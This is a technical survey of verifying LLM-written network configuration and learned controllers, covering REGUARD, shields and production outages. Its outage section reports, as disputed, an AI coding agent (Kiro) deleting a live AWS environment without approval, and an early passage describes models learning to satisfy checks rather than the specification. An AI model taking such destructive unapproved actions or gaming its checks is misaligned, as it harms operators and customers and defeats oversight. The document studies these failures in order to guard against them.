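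Vargas and colleagues attribute the smaller totals for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini to 64 and 60 files that had already passed both scanners and so needed no repair. This cannot be right, because only about 35 of Claude's files and 2 of Gemini's passed Checkov in the first round, by their own figures. Most of the missing files probably became invalid when the model revised them. If so, the repairs caused regressions that the published pass rates do not show.

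An auditor can guard against a model that learns to satisfy the checks rather than the specification by keeping some checks out of the feedback loop. For a network, the loop could use half of the specification's statements as feedback, and the auditor could test the resulting configuration against the other half. A large difference between the two pass rates would suggest this problem. The auditor can use each set of held-out statements only once, because any failure that someone feeds back to the model becomes part of the loop.

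### Requests with more than one meaning

When a request has two reasonable meanings, even a perfect check cannot determine which one the user intended. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* that this problem will remain even if models stop making mistakes, because no model can know the user's intent either.

The example is a route map, an ordered list of rules from which a router applies the first one that matches a given route. The existing rules, in order, reject routes that came through certain networks, reject routes to certain addresses, and accept routes with a local preference of 300. The user asks for a new rule that accepts routes to 100.0.0.0/16 with the tag 300:3 and sets their metric to 55. The metric is a number that other networks use to choose between paths.

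GPT-4 wrote the rule correctly, but the request did not specify its position in the list, and that position determines whether the configuration does what the user intended. Suppose a route to 100.0.0.0/16 has the right tag but came through one of the unwanted networks. If the new rule is at the top of the list, the router accepts the route and sets its metric to 55. If it is at the bottom, an older rule rejects the route first.

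Mondal and colleagues built a prototype called Clarify that asks the user to choose. GPT-4 first writes the rule and a short formal description of the request. The user reads the description, and Batfish checks that the rule matches it. Batfish then searches for a route whose outcome would differ between the rule's two possible positions. Clarify shows the user this route with both outcomes, and the user picks one.

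Having the user read the description is an important safeguard, because GPT-4 could misunderstand the request in the same way in both the rule and the description. Details can easily shift, as in the published example, where GPT-4's rule excludes address blocks smaller than a certain size. The researchers intended this limit, but the printed request doesn't mention it.

Clarify asks about a concrete route, so the user doesn't have to work out how the rules interact. If the new rule overlaps with many existing ones, the proposed method starts with the middle one and asks whether that rule or the new one should handle a route that matches both. Each answer eliminates about half of the possible positions for the new rule, so a list with 100 overlapping rules would need at most seven questions. The prototype compares only the top and bottom of the list.

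The method assumes that the new rule can do what the user wants from a single position. If the new rule should override rule 1 but give way to rule 2, which is below rule 1, no position works, because any place above rule 1 is also above rule 2. The user would have to split the new rule into two.

Overlapping rules are common, though much more so in some networks than in others. At a large cloud provider, 69 of 237 access lists (ordered rules that allow or block packets) contained overlapping rules, and 48 of them had more than 20 overlaps. Of the provider's 800 routing policies, 140 contained overlaps, but only 3 of these had more than 20. In a university's network, only 2 of 169 route maps had any. Of the university's 11,088 access lists, 37.7% had overlapping rules with opposite effects. The share falls to 18.6% without the cases where one rule is an exception to a broader one, such as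 a final rule that blocks everything else.

In a test on three routers, Clarify built 14 route maps with 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 got every rule right on the first attempt, so the only uncertainty left in this test was about what the user wanted. Mondal and colleagues call the system a toy demonstration and say it needs trials with real operators.

### Letting models translate and solvers reason

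Clarify uses a language model to write configuration and Batfish to search for differences. Hè and Apostolaki argued in July 2026 for a similar division throughout network management. They consider language models good at translating between notations but unreliable over long chains of reasoning, where an early mistake carries through to every later step. They therefore recommend that a model translate the network's records into logical rules and a solver draw the conclusions.

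Hè and Apostolaki's system, TypoNet, tests each rule before using it. A language model proposes a rule about how networks behave, a second component searches recorded observations for a counterexample, and the model revises the rule until none remains. The model wrote 121 of the final 128 rules in three hours for $18.60, after 214 counterexamples. When they planted 50 wrong rules, the testing caught 48.

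The rules matched 97.4% of the held-out network behaviour with testing, but only 41% without it. The experiment therefore supports translation by the model only when something checks the result.

Once the rules exist, the solver can follow long chains of them quickly. It took at most 34 milliseconds to correctly answer a question about the effects of taking a link out of service, which required 23 rules across 11 hops. A language model with the same facts could answer only the simplest of the four test questions.

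Hè and Apostolaki also gave the rules and the solver to language models as a tool for finding faults. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model names most of the faulty devices and few healthy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.672 alone and 0.757 with the tool. With the same rules as plain text and no solver, it scored 0.710, so nearly half of the improvement came from reading correct rules and the rest from the solver. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, rose from 0.41 to 0.511.

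Without the tool, the larger models reported a fault in almost every healthy network. The tool made these false alarms two to three times rarer, but somewhere between a third and a half of healthy networks were still reported as faulty.

All of this concerns modelling networks and finding faults. Hè and Apostolaki did not ask the models to write configuration, so the case for dividing the work that way rests on analogy. They acknowledge that their general rules omit vendor-specific features, which cause over 30% of production failures, and that the rules go out of date within hours unless someone updates them as the network changes.

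A more basic objection is that translation may be harder than assumed. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested translation on 587 cloud access policies, files that define who may use which resources. They asked a model to explain each policy in English, then asked it in a new conversation to rebuild the policy from that explanation. A solver checked whether the original and the copy allowed the same requests.

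Grok 3 did best, with 93.7% of its copies equivalent to the originals. The figure was 36.0% for Claude, also running as a reasoning model, and between 15.4% and 45.8% for models without a reasoning mode. Yet when the reasoning models explained their copies, the new explanations were at least 90% similar to the old ones by a standard measure of text similarity. A fluent and consistent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a policy is right. Some failures may have come from details missing in the explanation, but a user's request would usually omit details too.

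Vatsa and colleagues conclude that using language models to write policies is paradoxical. If the user supplies a complete and precise specification, ordinary software can turn it into a policy without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's policy against.

The paradox doesn't cover the cases between having a complete specification and having none. A user who can't write a complete specification can often answer a specific question about one route or one request, as in Clarify. A partial specification, such as a rule that the customer database must never be public, can also rule out the most serious errors while leaving the rest of the configuration to the model.

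Their own tool instead uses a language model to make a finished policy easier to read. Software computes an exact description of the requests the policy allows, and the model shortens it. The tool then calculates how closely the short version matches the exact one, and discards the short version if the match falls below a limit set by the user. In a study of people reviewing policy changes, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. It helps reviewers with policies from any source, including handwritten ones.

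## Searching for failures in simulation and guarding against them

Unlike an access policy, which stays fixed while a solver examines it, a controller that resets a sending rate every few milliseconds keeps changing the network it measures. Proving properties of this feedback loop is often infeasible, but an auditor can run the loop in a simulator or emulator and search for conditions in which the controller performs badly. The operator can then add a guard, a runtime check that blocks or corrects the controller's actions.

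### Low scores and avoidable failures

The obvious search, for conditions where the controller scores lowest, tends to find outages. Suppose an auditor tests a congestion controller and several older methods in the same three scenarios, measuring how many megabits per second each delivers.

| Scenario | Controller | Best older method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link almost down | 1 | 2 | 1 |
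| Fast link with occasional packet loss | 6 | 95 | 89 |
| Ordinary traffic | 90 | 92 | 2 |

A search for the lowest score returns the first scenario, in which no method could have done well, but the operator should worry about the second. Random tests can also waste effort, because many random sequences of conditions are either easy or hopeless for every controller.

Hè and colleagues therefore built REGUARD to search for regret, the best reference reward minus the controller's reward in the same scenario:

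R(e) = max J(π′; e) − J(π; e).

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of network conditions over time. J is the expected total reward, π is the controller under test, and the maximum is over the reference controllers π′. The last column of the table is the regret in each scenario.

### How REGUARD searches

REGUARD has an outer search that proposes scenarios and an inner step that finds the best reference for each one. For Sage, the congestion controller, it works as follows:

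1. The operator sets limits on the scenarios, such as a maximum loss rate, to exclude conditions that the real network will never see.
2. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, picks the link's bandwidth for the next interval, and in some versions also its loss and delay.
3. An emulator applies these conditions at the same moment to four separate copies of the link. One copy runs Sage and the others run the hand-designed methods BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each copy has its own queue, so the controllers can't disturb each other.
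4. REGUARD scores all four on throughput, delay and loss, and subtracts Sage's score from the best of the other three.
5. The search program receives this difference as its own reward and learns to propose conditions that increase it.

None of this requires a mathematical model of Sage or of the network. It does require an emulator that can run the real controller.

The second controller in the study, Park, assigns each incoming job to one of ten servers. Its references are three simple rules, which choose the server that would finish the job soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one. Pensieve's reference tries every sequence of bitrates over the next few video segments and keeps the best.

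Pensieve's reference is given the bandwidth of those segments in advance, which no real player has. If the connection drops without warning, the reference will already have lowered the bitrate, so some of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable. The references for Sage and Park are real methods that an operator could install, but REGUARD picks the best of three for each scenario afterwards. An operator who has to choose one method for all conditions would do worse than that.

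### What a found scenario proves

Suppose the search returns a scenario in which the controller earns 20 points and the three references earn 35, 50 and 60. The regret in this scenario is at least 40, because a reference earned 60 under the same conditions. The worst-case regret over all permitted scenarios is at least as large as the regret in any one of them, so it is also at least 40, no matter how poor the search was.

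An upper bound is much harder to get, because 40 can fall short of the true worst case for two reasons. The search may have missed a scenario in which the same references beat the controller by more. Call this shortfall ε. The references may also be weaker than the best possible controller, and δ is the amount by which they fall short of it in the true worst scenario. Hè and colleagues prove that

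worst-case regret ≤ measured regret + ε + δ.

With ε = 10 and δ = 15, the worst case lies between 40 and 65. But if the search got stuck among similar scenarios and ε is actually 300, the worst case could be up to 355. There is no way to tell from the search which ε is correct, because calculating it requires knowing the largest regret a perfect search would have found.

The paper calls the result a "near-tight certificate", but only if both errors are small. It reports no value for either, and its appendix states that the theorem does not guarantee a near-optimal search. A search that finds a regret of only 2 points is therefore weak evidence of safety.

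In the formal statement, the best possible controller means the best in a chosen reference class, so δ depends on that choice. If the class contains only BBR, Cubic and NewReno, δ is zero, but the bound then covers only Sage's regret relative to those three.

Measurement noise can make even the lower bound too high. If the auditor tries thousands of scenarios once each and keeps the largest gap, some of that gap is probably luck. Replaying the chosen scenario several times and averaging the results gives a more reliable figure.

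### What the search found in Sage, Park and Pensieve

The table gives the average gap between each controller and its reference.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Strongest other search | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage (performance) | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park (completion time) | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (logarithm of the gap in video quality) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

The abstract reports a performance loss of 43% to 64% for all three controllers, but the evaluation gives percentages only for Sage and Park. The gaps REGUARD found were larger than those found by the next-best search method: 1.6 times as large for Sage, 6.2 times for Park and, after converting from a log scale, 7.0 times for Pensieve.

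For Sage and Pensieve, random sampling was the strongest of the other search methods. It found larger gaps than three purpose-built tools, including one that searches directly for conditions that lower the controller's performance. Random scenarios therefore seem more useful than their reputation suggests, if the auditor also runs reference controllers on them. An auditor who lacks the resources to train a search program could reasonably start with random sampling.

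The scenarios also show how each controller fails. In the example from the first section, where Sage delivered 94% less than BBR, it had cut its sending rate sharply after occasional losses. In a second scenario, Sage recovered slowly when the link returned to 150 megabits per second after a spell at 5. BBR had more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

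When many small jobs arrived, Park sent 76% of all jobs to a single slow server, compared with 6% under ordinary workloads. At least one fast server was idle during 98% of these decisions. Assigning each job to the server that would finish it earliest sent most of the same jobs to fast servers.

Pensieve's largest gaps are less convincing. In the most extreme mismatch, it chose 4.3 megabits per second while the reference chose 300 kilobits, on a link that carried 0.001 megabits per second. A four-second segment would take 20 minutes to download at the lower bitrate and nearly five hours at the higher one. The viewer would have given up either way, but the scoring formula subtracts 4.3 points per second of waiting. This one choice would therefore produce a regret of about 69,000 points, roughly the average gap REGUARD reports for Pensieve.

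Regret therefore removes scenarios in which every controller does equally badly, but not those in which all of them fail by different amounts. An auditor can exclude these scenarios too by requiring the reference to reach an acceptable level of service, or by setting a realistic minimum bandwidth.

### Do learned controllers fail worse than older ones?

*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, but measured damage differently. It tested two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, against hand-designed ones. Canopy is the controller that Yang and colleagues trained with a verifier in the loop.

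At first the adversary tried to lower the controllers' usual reward. This made the results hard to compare, because it raised the delay of some controllers and lowered the throughput of others. Sending less also shortens the queue, so a drop in throughput might have been a trade for lower delay. The final version tries to lower the share of the link that the controller uses, and is penalized if the queueing delay falls below its normal level.

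In one experiment, the adversary distorted each controller's reading of the minimum round-trip time, the time a packet and its reply take on an empty network. With errors of up to 50%, link utilization fell by 3 percentage points for Canopy and 8 for Orca, compared with 10 for Vegas and 15 for BBR, which are both hand-designed.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the adversary changed the bandwidth of the link between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Chen and colleagues trained one adversary for each of six controllers, kept the worst sequence each adversary produced, and ran all six controllers on every sequence. They compared each result with the same controller's average on random sequences. The last column below applies the idea of regret to their published figures by comparing each controller with the best of the six on the same sequence. Both columns are in percentage points of link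 use.

| Controller | Largest drop from its own average | Largest shortfall against the best of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca (learned) | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| Illinois | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| LP | 29.6 | 34.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first measure that learned controllers are more robust. Learned controllers still do best on the second measure, but Orca's lead over Illinois almost disappears. On the sequence designed to hurt Orca, Illinois and Cubic both used about 10 percentage points more of the link than Orca did, with shorter queues, so Orca's failure there was avoidable. The second measure is unfair to Vegas and LP because it leaves out delay. Vegas gives up throughput to keep queues short, and LP is meant to yield to other traffic.

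The sequences may not be very realistic either. The average change per step was limited to 48 megabits per second to prevent wild swings. But two numbers drawn at random between 1 and 96 differ by only about 32 on average, so the limit allows larger average swings than a random sequence would have.

Learned controllers did less well in an earlier comparison. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours in an emulated network. They tested Orca, Sage, Astraea and Vivace, which all learn in some way, against Cubic and version 3 of BBR. In one test, they changed the bandwidth and round-trip time at random every 10 seconds, keeping the round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Cubic used the link best, followed by BBR. Sage had the lowest average, and Astraea achieved less than half of what was possible.

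Mazilu and colleagues attribute much of this to how the controllers treat delay. Orca and Astraea compare the current round-trip time with the lowest they have measured. If the route becomes longer, they treat the extra delay as queueing and slow down. CCLab kept the link's delay fixed at 10 milliseconds, and Chen and colleagues expected changes in delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth. That expectation may be wrong for learned controllers, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. It is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Orca, Sage and Astraea did only slightly better when Mazilu and colleagues held the round-trip time constant.

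That second test also varied the rate of random packet loss between 0% and 5%, and Mazilu and colleagues conclude that these three controllers resist such loss. This seems to conflict with REGUARD's finding that Sage overreacts to it. However, the test both added loss and removed the changes in delay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of loss. BBR collapsed in this test because version 3 limits its rate once losses exceed 2%. Sage's regret relative to BBR would therefore have been small even if Sage had done badly.

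Most of these measures miss harm to other users. Orca took almost 100 times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow when it shared a link with several of them and the link had little buffer space. REGUARD omits fairness between flows from its score for Sage and leaves it to future work, so a controller could show zero regret while it starves other flows.

Faults in the test network can also hide unfairness. The Astraea paper reported extremely fair bandwidth sharing, but Mazilu and colleagues could not fully reproduce it. They found that the published test set-up included a queue that divides bandwidth evenly by itself, and they suspect that this queue produced the earlier result.

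### Correcting a controller with threshold rules

Retraining is the usual response to a failure, but it also changes the controller's behavior in other conditions. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with 20% adversarial sequences, which raised its link utilization from 85% to 92% on the sequence designed to degrade its performance. But its average queueing delay on standard synthetic tests rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. In the REGUARD study, retraining made Sage's gap under ordinary conditions up to 15 times larger.

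A guard leaves the neural network alone. REGUARD builds one from the scenarios it has found:

1. It replays each scenario and compares the controller's actions with those of the winning reference.
2. It marks a state as risky if the scenario had high regret and the reference did better from that state. Each risky state gets the label "back off" or "push harder". If the right direction is unclear, the label is "abstain".
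3. It runs the controller in ordinary conditions and records the distribution of every reading. This supplies thresholds such as "loss above the 95th percentile".
4. A rule-learning program finds combinations of thresholds that predict the labels.
5. In operation, the guard compares the current readings with the rules before each action. If no rule matches, the controller's action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard moves Sage's action up or down by a fixed step Δ. For Pensieve and Park, it picks the network's favourite among the choices that the rules allow.
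6. REGUARD searches again, this time against the guarded controller, adds the new failures to its records and learns all the rules afresh.

One of Sage's rules has the guard increase the sending rate when losses have just surged, the round-trip time is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. This is sensible because a short round-trip time suggests that the queue is empty, so the losses probably don't come from congestion.

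REGUARD's first round of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park on scenarios of the same type that were not used to learn the rules. The gap under ordinary conditions also shrank, by 19% to 36%. The guard is fast enough for Sage, which has 10 milliseconds for each decision. Sage used 41% of that time without the guard and 48% to 50% with it.

A new search against the guarded controller is a tougher test because it can look for scenarios that the rules don't cover. These are the average gaps it found after each round.

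| Controller | No guard | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithm) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

(The paper gives Park's starting gap as 43.5% in one experiment and 33.5% in this one, without explaining the difference.)

The improvement is large and the search was free to adapt, so it is good evidence that the rules fix more than a few recorded cases. But Hè and colleagues go too far when they conclude that REGUARD "fundamentally shrinks the worst-case performance gap", because each figure in the table comes from a search and is at best a lower bound on that gap. The true worst case for the guarded Sage might be 4%, or much higher in a scenario that the search program has not learned to construct.

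### A correction can break a proof

The rule for Sage raises the sending rate when losses cross a threshold. The guarded controller could therefore violate the specification that more loss never produces a higher rate, even if someone had proved that Sage's network satisfies it. A small increase in loss that crosses the threshold can trigger the rule and add Δ to the action.

The rule can also be wrong about the cause of the losses. On a link with almost no buffer space, real congestion causes losses without a long queue, so the readings might match the rule's conditions. The guard would then send more traffic into a congested link.

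For Sage's kind of guard, there is a simple limit on the damage to a robustness proof. Suppose that a small change of input never moves the network's action by more than d. The guard adds −Δ, 0 or +Δ, so the two guarded actions can differ by at most

d + 2Δ.

Keeping the result within the controller's permitted range cannot increase this difference. The operator can therefore keep a slightly weaker version of the proof by choosing a small Δ, though a smaller step also corrects less of each failure. Pensieve and Park have no similar limit, because the guard may replace one choice with a very different one. An auditor should verify the controller and the guard together, which is feasible for one-step specifications because threshold rules add only a modest number of cases.

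### A verified program as a fallback

An older design by Zhu and colleagues does give a guarantee for as long as the controller runs. Before each action by the neural network, a guard called a shield uses a model of the system to predict the next state. If that state is outside the inductive invariant of a simple verified program, the shield uses the program's action instead.

The two autoscalers from the section on control logic show why this works. The original policy sometimes removed too many replicas. The corrected one kept the load at or below 0.4, as long as the incoming work never needed more than four fully busy replicas. In this example, the original policy runs the service and the corrected one is the fallback.

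At a load of 0.4 with no errors, the original policy requests 6 replicas. The current work would fully occupy four replicas, so spreading it over 6 would raise the load to 0.67, which is outside the invariant. The guard rejects the request and uses the corrected policy's 14 replicas, which lower the load to 0.29. Every step either passes the prediction test or uses a policy already proved to keep the load within the limit, so the load never leaves the safe set. The proof doesn't depend on how the original policy works, so it would still hold if someone retrained that policy.

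In this example, a guard that always assumes the maximum amount of work would override the original policy almost all the time in a healthy service. Under that assumption, any request for fewer than 10 replicas could raise the load above 0.4, and the policy makes such a request whenever the load exceeds the error rate. A guard that could measure the incoming work accurately would intervene much less.

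Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated systems, running each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Without shields, the neural networks broke their safety limits in eight systems. The shields prevented every violation. The network controlling a pendulum failed in 60 runs without a shield, and the shield needed only 65 interventions to prevent these failures. In the most difficult system, an oscillator with 18 variables, the shield intervened 93,703 times, about 2% of decisions. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

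One of the systems was a model of data-centre cooling, with three server racks that heat each other. The network never let the racks overheat, so the shield never intervened. The network took an average of 14.6 steps to reach a steady state, while the verified program on its own took 40.1. An operator could keep the faster controller and still have the program's guarantee, with about 5% more computing time. But a simulation in which the shield never intervenes doesn't test the fallback in practice, so an auditor should force some unsafe actions to confirm that the switch to the program works.

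### When the guarantee applies

The guarantee from a shield depends on its model. Suppose the work arriving at the autoscaled service rises to 5.5 replicas' worth, although the proof assumed no more than 4. With 10 replicas running and no errors, the load reaches 0.55. The corrected policy's overload unit becomes active above 0.5, so the policy requests 10 + 40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.55 = 19.5 replicas, above the operator's limit of 15. The proof would no longer apply because its assumption about arriving work had been violated, even though the guard was working as designed.

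When Zhu and colleagues made a simulated pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, a network trained for the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. They had to compute a new program and a new invariant, which took about ten minutes, less than half the time needed to train a network. Their method can allow for disturbances within known limits, but someone still has to establish those limits for the real system.

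A shield also needs accurate readings. If a faulty meter reports a load of 0.2 when the true load is 0.8, the controller and the shield both act on the wrong value. A separate measurement for the shield, such as a count of requests at the network's entrance, would protect against this better than a more elaborate proof.

REGUARD's rules correct the controller in states that resemble past failures. They use no invariant or prediction step, and neither the decision to intervene nor the size of the correction has been proved correct. This may still be the best available option for Sage, because a shield would need a reliable model of the kernel, the queues and the changing link. For a smaller problem, such as choosing the number of replicas, the model is simple enough that an operator should ask for a verified fallback.

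The same approach works for written configuration. An operator can run each new set of router files through a control-plane verifier and keep the previous files if the new ones fail. Every set the network adopts then has a proof, whichever language model wrote it. But the previous files need checking too, because keeping them could overload a link that has lost half its capacity since the operator approved them.

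## Deployments and outages: evidence from production

Proofs and simulations cover only the conditions someone has modelled. Production systems also meet conditions nobody thought of, so an auditor should look at how similar controllers and generated files have behaved in service. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that run these systems. A claim is self-reported if only the company vouches for it, measured if someone outside the company observed it, and disputed if another account contradicts it.

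### The Borg scheduling rule

If the jobs on a machine use up its memory while some of its processors are still idle, no further job can use those processors, and they are stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would rank machines so as to strand less capacity, and Google DeepMind printed the result in its paper on the system. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

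−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

The formula is short enough to analyse by hand. The sum m/c + c/m has its lowest value, 2, when c and m are equal, so a machine scores well if the job would take the same share of both resources. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, although it has more free memory, because the job would leave it with 4 processors and 56 gigabytes. If two machines are equally balanced, the one with more free resources scores higher.

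More free memory can therefore lower a machine's score. The rule would violate a specification that required the score to be monotonic in free memory, but the mistake would be in the specification. The formula also divides by zero if a job requests no processor capacity or no memory, and the printed code doesn't guard against this. Borg may not accept such jobs, but an auditor should check whether it does.

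Google tested candidate rules in a simulator of its data centres, using past records of workloads and capacity. It then tried the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. The rule beat the one in production, so Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. The paper reports that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. The average saving of 0.7% is Google's own figure from these measurements. The paper's account of the rollout gives no margin of error or results for individual clusters, and does not mention stages.

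Google DeepMind describes the rule's decisions as "effectively correct by construction", because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. The mask in the steel mill gave the same kind of protection. A bad rule in Borg could not place a job on a machine that was too small, but it could still waste capacity in every data centre.

That limit on the possible harm probably explains why a simulator and a held-out test were enough. The same paper describes a stricter procedure for code that could corrupt results. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that runs a large language model, Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

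Google preferred the rule to a neural policy trained with reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. However, the paper gives no figures for the neural policy, so outsiders cannot judge how close the two were.

A second rule from AlphaEvolve decides how to split large matrix multiplications when Google trains its Gemini models. Google collected matrix sizes from its engineers, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half as a test. Google reports that the multiplications ran 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Again, the rule can only affect speed, because every way of splitting the multiplication gives the same mathematical result.

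Google now also documents AlphaEvolve for outside customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, they must supply working code and the metrics for judging new versions. A customer with an unrealistic simulator would get a rule that does well in that simulator, and Google's good results in its own data centres would not be evidence of how that rule performs in production.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

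Amazon Web Services (AWS) has disclosed a more cautious use of AI in production. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent delivered a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later, and an engineer then decided what to do.

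By the team's own count, 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. This is a sensible design, but the percentage doesn't measure the consequences of an action. About 31 of every 1,000 actions could still change something, and a single deletion can cause an outage.

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times attributed the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, summarises that report and Amazon's first response. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Amazon later published a longer reply.

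| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What did Kiro do? | It deleted the service's environment and recreated it, without human intervention | It was a "coincidence" that AI tools played a part; the published reply does not mention a deletion |
| How long did the outage last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let an AI tool act on its own | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
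| Did a second person have to approve the change? | No, although this would be normal | AWS made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Was there another such incident? | Yes, an earlier one with a tool called Amazon Q Developer | At first: it affected no customer-facing AWS service. Later: the claim that it affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The cause is disputed, but the accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and that the permissions were too broad. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, the outage required both an agent that chose to delete a live environment and a role that allowed it, so the disagreement is mostly about which one to call the cause.

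Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual action. The permissions did allow that, but this doesn't show how often an agent would delete a live environment compared with an engineer who has the same permissions. An operator needs to know this before giving an agent that access. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this without published counts.

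### An empty DNS record

Conventional software, not a learned controller, generated the configuration behind the two larger outages of late 2025. In both, production machines applied the configuration without anyone checking it first. An operator could deploy a learned controller's output the same way, so the outages are useful evidence about how generated configuration fails.

The first outage began late on 19 October in AWS's Northern Virginia region, when customers and many of AWS's own services lost their connection to the DynamoDB database. Programs find DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the name into network addresses. Two kinds of program keep these addresses up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three independent copies of the Enactor then apply the plans to DNS.

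AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how two of the Enactors interfered with each other. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. The second Enactor picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it everywhere.
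3. The second Enactor begins a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main regional name. It doesn't repeat its check, so it overwrites plan 150 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100. The name now has no addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

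AWS needed almost 12 more hours to recover fully. A system that manages physical servers had lost its connections to them during the outage. It tried to restore so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and AWS had no established procedure for this situation.

Another control loop then failed because automatic health checks tested new servers before their network configuration had arrived. The results alternated between healthy and failing, so the automation kept removing working servers from DNS and putting them back. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic removal. AWS planned to limit how much capacity the automation can remove, which is the kind of guard described in the previous section.

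This explanation is self-reported. It is more convincing than most company statements because AWS describes its own design errors step by step.

### A file that was too long

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model takes its list of inputs, called features, from a file. A database query generates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

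Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, engineers changed database permissions, which gave a query access to a second database. The query did not specify which database to use, so it returned duplicate rows. These rows went into a file that normally listed about 60 features, and the duplicates pushed it past the 200-feature limit of the software that reads it. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

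The numbers in the report are not quite consistent. It describes the file as doubling in size in one place and the rows as "more than" doubling in another. Twice 60 is only 120, well below the limit, so the rows must have more than tripled to exceed it. The report does not give the actual number.

The fault was also hard to recognise. Engineers were updating the database in stages, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Every five minutes, the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it recovered and failed repeatedly. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. They restored an old version of the file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

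An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites set to block bots would also have blocked many real visitors. Monitoring that checked only for crashes and error pages would not have detected this.

ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors Internet services, independently measured the timing and symptoms of the failures. It recorded server errors rather than lost connections, starting at about 11:30 UTC, close to Cloudflare's reported start of 11:28. It relies on Cloudflare's own review for the root cause, which is therefore self-reported.

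### Which check would have worked

The answers in the table are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Check | Cost Explorer | DynamoDB | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the decision logic | Not feasible for a language model | Yes, if it covers several Enactors at once | No, the bot model was not at fault |
| Check of the output | Yes, a rule against deleting live environments | Only if it also covers deletions | Yes, a row count |
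| Limit on permissions | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Staged rollout | Little help | Little help | Yes |

A role that could not delete a live environment would have been the simplest way to prevent the Cost Explorer outage. It would have worked whichever tool the engineer used, so even Amazon's version of events supports it. A preview of the changes, like the one from Terraform's "plan" command, would also have worked if a program had checked it and blocked any deletions. Trying the change in one region first would have helped little, because the outage affected only one region.

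Checking each DNS plan before applying it would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage. Plan 100 may have been good when the Planner wrote it. The empty record came from a deletion, so the specification has to cover the live system, requiring that every name always have at least one address and that no program delete a plan that is in use.

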